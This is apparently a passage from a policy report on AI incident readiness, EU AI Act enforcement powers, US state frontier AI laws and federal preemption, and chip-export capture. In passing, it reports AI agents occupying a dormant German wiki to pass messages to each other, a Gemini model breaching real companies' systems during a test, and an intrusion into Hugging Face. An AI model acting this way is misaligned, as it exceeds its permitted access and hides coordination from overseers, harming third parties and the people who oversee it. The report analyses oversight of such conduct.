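The researchers searched public records for specific facts, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They gave each country one of five grades on each indicator and counted the top two as "relatively stable arrangements". To qualify for incident reporting, a country needed an official channel, a legal duty to report and evidence that officials had handled an actual case since the start of 2024. Only six of the 24 countries qualified. About 40% qualified for emergency response and coordination,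 and seven countries did for cross-border notification, which includes sharing cases and holding joint exercises, so at most six can have stable arrangements in all three areas. By comparison, 16 qualified for monitoring risks and 16 for setting standards.

These counts may understate readiness. They exclude general cybersecurity rules, so a country could have an excellent cyber agency and still get a low grade. Missing public evidence also counted as a "no", which penalises secretive governments and those with poor websites. The sample includes 13 high-income countries and only three from the lower-middle- and low-income groups, so the results do not describe the world as a whole.

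The assessment could also make a government look more prepared than it is. A country can earn a top grade for emergency response with a plan, a coordination procedure and one exercise, even if 60% of its responders are on furlough when an emergency comes.

International institutions offer little backup. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, concludes that none yet seems well suited to manage a global AI crisis. Most cannot enforce their decisions, and the United Nations is too slow and lacks the technical capacity to keep up with AI. It also works by consensus, which tends to limit agreements to what the most reluctant member will accept. The United States has withdrawn from several international bodies, including the World Health Organization. Neither the United States nor China currently wants enforceable limits on its AI industry.

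Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Its stated purposes include safe AI development, but it is too new to have shown that it could coordinate an emergency response. Countries have more practice working together on public health emergencies. In April, the World Health Organization ran a multinational exercise to test how countries would share information and move staff during an outbreak.

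Chatham House also suggests that lasting international rules may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing hurts politicians more than cooperating. This is plausible, but governments would then be designing an emergency system during a crisis, with whatever staff and channels they already had.

### Money and authority after the November outages

Crises can also give neglected agencies more money and power. In mid-November 2026, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's telecommunications system grounded flights across the United States. Microsoft's services failed for hours, and Chase Bank and United Airlines also had outages. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was "98%" certain that none of this was a cyberattack, according to Hindustan Times' *Markwayne Mullin to testify before House over flight disruptions*.

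On 25 November the White House waived the limits on CISA's hiring. It said the agency had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected to hire over 400 more in the coming months (MeriTalk, *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*). It also announced plans to put its own cyber policy teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026), in the conservative outlet Townhall, presents these steps as a response to the recent outages and cyberattacks.

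The outages probably sped up an existing plan. MeriTalk's *Mullin* (2026) reports that Mullin told Congress in June he wanted to recruit roughly 600 people over about a year, and the White House's two figures add up to about the same number. The waiver does seem to change the plan, since Mullin had expected to start rebuilding only after the Senate confirmed a director.

CISA's funding is less secure than its permission to hire. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut the agency's funding by $385 million and eliminate about 867 posts, more than the hiring push would fill. New recruits also need time to learn the networks they protect, so people hired in response to a crisis will mostly be useful in later ones.

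## European Union enforcement against frontier AI developers

The European Union has a statute, the AI Act, for decisions like taking Fable 5 offline. American officials had to stretch export law to do that, and British ministers have no law that would let them do it. The Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the kind frontier developers train. The duties took effect in August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office.

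Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it trained on. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", which are dangers of large-scale harm from sources such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but Meta did not sign.

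### The order of the powers

A case normally starts with an information request. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission ask for a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

If the answers are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under the Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a provider may have to open up the model's weights and the computers that host it, and give testers every level of access its own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what the testers tried. The American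 and British institutes get only the access that developers agree to give, so the AI Office has much stronger legal authority than either.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk found to be serious in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider of a high-risk frontier model offers its own commitments first, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

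Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a request for corrective measures. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for withholding information or access, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives one of 1%. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

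In an emergency, the Commission can skip most of this sequence. The July rules let it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. The American order against Anthropic contained no comparable standard. Article 101 does not mention interim measures, so the first company subjected to them may ask the court whether procedural rules can create that power.

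### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers, but accounts differ on the date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, Mondaq gives 29 August, and Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) gives 1 September. The earliest date is the most likely because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and MLex, a regulatory news service, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received requests.

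Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other asked more than 30 companies for summaries of their training data and an account of how they follow EU copyright rules. These companies had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Most recipients were therefore probably answering questions about copyright rather than catastrophic risk.

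The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, according to Mondaq. Article 91 does not allow model providers to decline.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, convened the AI Office's panel of outside scientists on 9 October. On 6 November the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic more directly about the summer's incidents, asking how many there had been, which models had caused them and which had taken place in Europe. By then Google had also disclosed an incident. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

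Virkkunen's comments in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (9 November 2026) suggest that the Commission had not formally opened an investigation, although Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this inquiry one. She said that information requests always come first and that investigations are "also possible". Officials were still analysing the replies to the August requests, three months after the powers took effect.

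Virkkunen also admitted that the Commission lacked an overall picture of the incidents and had learned of some from the press. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". She said that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed reports, but that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

In one such case, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, making about 18,000 posts and using it to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered this before OpenAI or the AI Office did. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission later confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it arrived. The code of practice allows five days for reporting a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property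 or the environment. Nobody has shown that the wiki episode caused measurable harm, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. A developer that does not want to report an incident can use this uncertainty as an excuse.

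### Staffing the AI Office

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger oversight of AI risks, estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives almost the same number for the unit that evaluates models.

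Dagens PS, a Swedish business site, reports that the job will probably take more than 150 people, and its source also appears to be Touzet. If so, the office has less than a quarter of the enforcement staff it needs. Christoph cites a similar recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain, which calls for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Neither number comes with a published account of how many hours an evaluation takes, so they suggest a large gap but don't establish its exact size.

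The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. AP reported in July that the office was already expanding by that number, but Soares says the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. A later AFP report, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express, puts the office's staff at only about 125. The two totals may count different groups, but they do not suggest rapid growth. Even if all 38 recruits worked on enforcement, the team would have about 73 people, half of what Dagens PS says it needs.

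The EU pays its officials on a common scale based on grade and seniority, so the Commission cannot match an AI company's offer to one researcher. Dagens PS attributes slow recruitment to these rigid salaries. EU staff must also normally be citizens of a member state, which excludes many specialists in San Francisco and, since Brexit, in London. New permanent posts have to go through the annual budget, so the AI Office cannot create them in the weeks after an incident.

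Outside experts can fill some of the gap. The scientific panel has 60 members, and the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. The office can also hire independent evaluators. The July rules protect its independence by requiring the Commission to consider an evaluator's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. But this makes experts harder to find, because many people who know how to test frontier models do it for the companies that make them.

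### When a fine deters

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a decision about costs and benefits. Applied to a company, his reasoning gives a simple test. A penalty deters a violation if

p × F > G

where p is the probability that the company will have to pay, F is the size of the penalty and G is what the company gains from the violation.

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's run rate (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was close to $70 billion. The figure is unconfirmed and is not audited turnover. Three per cent of it is $2.1 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. A $1 million penalty, the most that California's SB 53 allows for a single violation, equals about seven and a half minutes of revenue.

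Suppose a developer skips a round of outside testing, releases its model a month early and gains $100 million. A $2.1 billion fine would deter this if the company thought it had more than a 4.8% chance of paying. A $1 million penalty would not deter it even if payment were certain, because the company would still be $99 million ahead.

The probability that a developer pays the fine depends on both technical capacity and political will. If the AI Office has a 30% chance of discovering the violation and the Commission then has a 20% chance of imposing the maximum fine, the probability is 6%. The expected penalty is $126 million, which is just enough to deter the violation. If a shortage of staff halves the chance of discovery, the expected penalty falls to $63 million and the violation becomes profitable. Hiring more investigators can therefore deter violations as much as raising the fine.

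These figures probably overstate the EU's power to deter violations. The Act requires fines to be proportionate, so a first offence is unlikely to cost the full 3%. The cap also depends on the previous year's turnover, which for a fast-growing company can be far below its current annualised revenue. If a developer now earning $70 billion a year had earned a third of that the year before, the maximum fine would be about $700 million, and the chance of paying it would have to exceed 14% to deter the same violation.

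The table compares the maximum penalties in European and American laws and bills. Its last column shows how long a company earning $70 billion a year would take to earn each sum. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in September 2026. Mills reports that the bill would also create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department.

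| Law or bill | Status | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Law | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |
| California SB 53 | Law | $1 million per violation | 7.5 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 7.5 minutes; 22.5 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Federal bill | $20 million a day for defying an order | 2.5 hours for each day |
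| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Federal bill | $250,000 per violation per day | Under 2 minutes for each day |

The small American penalties can add up if a regulator counts many violations or a company refuses to comply for months. At $20 million a day, a penalty under the Kill Switch Act would reach $2.1 billion after 105 days. A modest fine can also lead to much larger losses if customers leave or the finding helps people sue.

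The Commission's power to restrict a model may deter more than its fines. If, for example, the EU accounted for a fifth of a company's $70 billion annual revenue, keeping its models off the European market would cost the company almost $1.2 billion a month, and its losses would exceed the maximum fine in less than two months. But a ban would take away a tool that European businesses use, so the Commission would need considerable political will to impose one.

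### Pressure to hold back

The EU has already softened or postponed other parts of its AI rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those companies use to screen job applicants. Most of these duties had been due in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Commission also shelved a plan to make it easier to hold AI providers liable for harm.

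The Omnibus included a delay because companies needed technical standards showing how to comply, and the Commission's proposal tied the new timetable to whether these were ready. The package kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models, so it is weak evidence that the EU will be lenient with frontier developers. It also expanded the role of the AI Office, which now supervises AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as those inside very large online platforms.

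American opposition is a more direct threat to enforcement, since most frontier developers are American. In July the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition on large platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the US government might treat AI enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

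The Google fine shows that the Commission is sometimes willing to anger Washington. AI enforcement gives the United States an extra means of retaliation, because the Commission needs access to American models to test them. In May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier promised that the Commission would obtain Anthropic's Mythos if needed once its powers took effect, according to IAPP. AFP later reported that it took months for the EU to test Mythos after the American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

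Even with Article 92, a company could still face conflicting orders from Washington and Brussels. The Commission could fine the company or restrict its models, but a court might find it disproportionate to punish a company for obeying its own government.

### The dispute over internal testing

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) reported on a dispute over whether the EU's AI Act applies when a model causes harm while its developer is still testing it. Article 3(63) of the Act defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before their release. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, argue that this exclusion leaves Europeans unprotected during testing.

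The Commission rejects this reading. Regnier says the Act applies from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Another Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do not apply to testing itself, only once a model gets out and affects the EU market, and gave the Hugging Face intrusion as an example.

The definition's wording favours the critics on unreleased models. OpenAI attributes the intrusion chiefly to its unreleased model, but the European Commission could build a case on the released one, GPT-5.6 Sol, without settling the dispute over unreleased models. It can also point to duties that begin before release. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, providers must notify the Commission as soon as they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

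Even if its reading is right, the Commission can act only after a model has escaped. It could penalise OpenAI for an agent that attacked a European company, but it would have trouble demanding better containment while the model was still in the laboratory. Loss of control is one of the risks providers are expected to address under the Act, and the most useful time to intervene against it may be before release.

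### Early dialogue or early fines

The Commission began informal talks with providers in 2025. It calls these technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice" and says it will use its formal powers where they fall short. There is a good case for starting with talks, because a small office needs the companies' engineers to explain how their models and safeguards work, and people explain more freely when they are not preparing for a trial. Mondaq already advises providers to review their answers carefully before sending them, since mistakes could lead to fines.

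Dialogue can also produce results sooner. A developer could agree within weeks to isolate its test systems, while a fine would require preliminary findings, a chance for the developer to reply and probably a long court case. If the Commission brought its first case over internal testing and lost, the narrow reading of the Act would become settled law. The Commission can also make a company's commitments binding under Article 93, so it would not have to trust the company to keep an agreement.

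Christoph cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent. Its main duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok and Meta. None of these led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that the platforms began to take compliance more seriously. The precedent supports early proceedings more than informal talks, because the platforms were responding to formal investigations. The Commission also had more staff for that law and years of experience with competition cases.

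Touzet wants the Commission to use its powers "actively and early", because she expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. Companies that see no consequences will think a penalty less likely. The AI Office has also given dialogue enough time to work. It had been talking to providers for a year when its powers took effect, yet three months later Virkkunen was still learning of incidents from the news.

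The record so far suggests that talks are better suited to improving safeguards than to finding out what went wrong. The Commission could keep negotiating over safeguards while strictly requiring companies to answer its questions truthfully and completely. A fine for a false or incomplete answer would be a sensible first penalty, because the Commission would have to prove only that the company had intentionally or negligently misled it, not that a model was dangerous.

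## American state AI laws and the federal attempt to override them

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier AI developers. Since 2025 the White House and members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. Lawyers use the term preemption when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. None of the attempts had succeeded by December 2026, and the main House sponsors no longer agreed on whether states should be able to go further than Congress.

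### The three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked executive order. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which many AI rules don't cover. The law protects employees who report dangers, and only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties.

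California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it kills or injures someone, so the Hugging Face intrusion would not qualify on that ground. It might qualify under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but that category excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke.

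New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, notes that the act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but, unlike most such rules, does not protect whistleblowers. The legislature's first version would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a final text much closer to California's, without the ban, so neither state can stop a release under these laws.

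Illinois followed with SB 315, which its legislature passed shortly before the burst of federal activity in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has written much of the competing federal legislation, treats the three laws as closely related.

### Outside verification

Two California bills concern the outsiders who would check developers' safety work. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence if someone sued over harm the model caused. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would make auditors register with the state and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

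Companies tend to like this approach, which raises the suspicion that they are shaping their own rules. A developer that chooses and pays its verifier can switch to a more lenient one. If the certificate also protects it in court, the developer has even more reason to seek an easy test, and people harmed by a certified model may find it harder to win compensation.

But company support can also get a safety law passed. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, names third-party auditing among the few measures that both large developers and safety advocates already support. Third-party auditing also lets a state that cannot afford its own testers use private ones. Whether company support should raise suspicion about a particular law depends mostly on who can remove a bad verifier and what the developer gets in return for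 passing an audit. By those criteria, SB 813's legal defence deserves more suspicion than AB 1405's register, which would make auditors easier to hold to account.

### The first attempts to override state law

In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote to remove it, and the Senate did so on 1 July by 99 to 1.

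President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The threat covered only the funds in the $42.5 billion programme that were for purposes other than building networks.

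The plan depended on the Commerce Department, which had 90 days to identify the onerous laws and refer some of them to the task force. The Justice Department set up the task force in January, but by May the Commerce Department's evaluation had stalled, according to the National Law Review. Related work at the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had stalled too. States kept legislating, knowing they might lose money but not which laws could lead to that.

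Officials the order was meant to restrain also resisted it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, separately objected to the FCC's efforts.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its four-page framework said states could keep enforcing general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, but should not regulate how companies develop AI. The framework had no legal force, but later bills adopted this distinction.

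### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, Trahan and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while still letting them regulate how people use AI. For example, a state could bar employers from letting a model choose whom to hire, but it could not tell the developer how to test the model before release.

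In exchange, the draft offered the binding federal rules that the 2025 moratorium had lacked. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. The testing institute would get $300 million over three years. The main federal duties would expire along with the freeze unless Congress renewed them, so if Congress deadlocked, authority to regulate would eventually return to the states.

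A document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) listed two California laws that the draft would preempt at least in part, one on summaries of training data and one on marking AI-generated content. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), her office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would instead be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the new standards. But the draft did not distinguish between preempting state laws and federalizing them. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the wording could preempt all three frontier laws.

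Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current minimum in state law "into a federal ceiling". *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

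### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Obernolte split the draft into 11 bills to suit the House's committee system. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers of developer. Developers in each tier also have the duties of any tier below it. The financial thresholds take account of the previous 36 months.

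| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a risk report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan, register, undergo a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
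| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its safety work continuously |

The verification organisation would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. If it found that catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

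This is the fullest answer so far to the problems with the Fable order. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. However, a secretary could still use export law by citing another reason, such as access by foreign spies. The new power also might not have applied to Fable, because the bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and Amazon's researchers had shown nothing close to that.

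The commerce secretary would also appoint the under secretary who licenses the verifiers and writes the rules. A White House that pressured the testing institute could pressure this office too. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry, but the developer would still pay the verifier that has to warn of any danger. An employee who disagreed with the verifier would have no recourse under the bill, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

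The July bill preempted less than the June draft. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, so the bar seems to cover existing laws despite the word "new". California's whistleblower protections have a better chance of surviving because they fall outside the three areas. The narrower scope won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft.

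Timing is another risk in replacing state rules with federal ones. The under secretary would have 180 days to set minimum standards for safety plans. If the state laws stopped applying as soon as the president signed the bill, developers could spend about six months under weaker rules than before, or longer if the office missed its deadline, as federal agencies often do.

### A federal minimum

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that in October the AI developer circulated a draft bill that would let the federal government block dangerous models but would preempt certain state laws. In June the company had said that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are compatible if Anthropic considers its draft strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than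 the FRONTIER Act. A company that proposes safety rules and preemption together may sincerely want both, but legislators still have to decide whether the safety rules justify preempting state laws.

Trahan changed her position on preemption on 19 November, after her party won control of both chambers. In a release carried by Targeted News Service, she announced an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the new version uses "floor preemption", which lets a state law survive if it protects people more than the federal one. For example, New York could keep a 72-hour deadline for incident reports if Congress allowed 15 days. Lau and colleagues add that the revision would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

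Courts would sometimes struggle to decide which law protects people more. If a state required faster reports than federal law does, but for fewer kinds of incident, each law would be stricter in one respect. Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by letting states add any duty that a developer can meet without breaking federal law.

On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety plans, incident reports and outside checks. Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that it would include "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. She calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set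 their own safeguards. The sponsors were still collecting comments on the text, so it remained unclear how officials would use the emergency power and how a company could challenge it.

### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption argue that a model trained in one state reaches users in all of them, so a state that regulates AI development regulates it for the whole country. Obernolte and Trahan made this argument in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They praised much of the states' work but said that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines", and that bipartisan rules would be more likely to outlast changes of government. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy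 and national security.

Their other main argument is that complying with many different laws is expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Even an easy rule becomes expensive if each state requires a different form by a different date, and the expense is a greater burden for a start-up than for Google. Trahan's office made a similar complaint about California's law on training data, which applies to developers of every size.

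The trade group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions. The total is also a poor guide to the effects of the frontier laws, because most of the 131 laws concern other subjects. The three frontier laws apply to a few of the world's richest companies and have similar requirements, so a company that already writes a safety plan for California can send much the same plan to New York.

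The argument from national security is stronger. Only the federal government can give testers classified information about weapons and negotiate with China. This is a reason for Congress to create federal powers, but it could do so without removing the states' powers. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the June draft as written but called a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers "an excellent first step".

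### Whether more enforcers make oversight sturdier

Having several enforcers helps most when they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. State attorneys general do not work for the president, most are elected by their state's voters, and their offices stay open during a federal shutdown. When Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule in January 2025, no federal law replaced it, but California had its own law in force within a year.

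Suppose the federal government has a 0.41 probability of responding fully to an incident, as in the earlier example, and each of three states has a 0.3 probability. If their responses are independent, at least one government responds about 80% of the time (1 − 0.59 × 0.7³). But all four may depend on the developer to report the incident. If the developer reports only half the time and the governments have no other way of learning about it, the figure falls to 40%, slightly less than for a federal government that acts alone but always learns of incidents. Better detection would help much more than adding another state or two.

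States can also do less in an emergency. California can sue a company that broke its own safety plan, but SB 53 does not let it order a model offline. States lack testing staff comparable to the federal or British institute's. They can hire experts, but they have less reason to build permanent teams while Congress may abolish their authority. One sentence in a federal statute could end the main duties under all three laws at once, so they are a weaker backup than three independent laws would be.

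Congress can also give states a role in enforcing a federal law. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and seek penalties, though state legislatures would lose the power to write their own rules. This would allow states that have no frontier law to take part in enforcement. Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, and some of the new officeholders may be more willing to act than the Justice Department. However, only the commerce secretary could suspend a model.

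## Company influence on chip export licensing

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous AI model. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already has a similar power over the chips used to train models, because it decides which foreign buyers get an export licence. In 2025 and 2026 the department relaxed its limits on sales to China after months of lobbying by Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. The department also took until November 2026 to blacklist an Nvidia customer it had been investigating since 2024. Both the relaxed limits and the delay suited Nvidia, but that alone does not show regulatory capture.

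### A test for capture

The theory of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An industry has good reason to seek the state's help because the state can compel people in ways companies cannot. It may want subsidies, fixed prices, limits on substitute products or a ban on new competitors. For example, when Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. Voters cannot decide every such rule themselves, so they leave it to representatives, whom a small, organised industry can influence more easily than the public can.

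Stigler was mostly describing companies that want the state to restrict their rivals, whereas Nvidia wanted fewer restrictions on its own sales. Later scholars widened the theory to cover regulation that is too weak, and they have also criticised his evidence. A retrospective in ProMarket says that he "overclaims". He inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it, but nearly every rule benefits somebody, so this method will nearly always suggest that a rule was made to serve a particular group.

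Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher standard. Someone who alleges capture must say what the public interest required, in terms that others could prove wrong, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, but think false diagnoses are more common.

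In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to become friendlier to the railroads as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof of regulatory capture, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new system, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it should. The difference matters for chip export controls because, if Nvidia has weakened them, abolishing them would give the company everything it asked for.

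### How AI companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, studied the means by which industry influences American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Four channels came up most often:

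- agenda-setting, in which companies steer the debate towards some problems and away from others (15 interviews)
- advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings (13)
- academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence policymakers (10)
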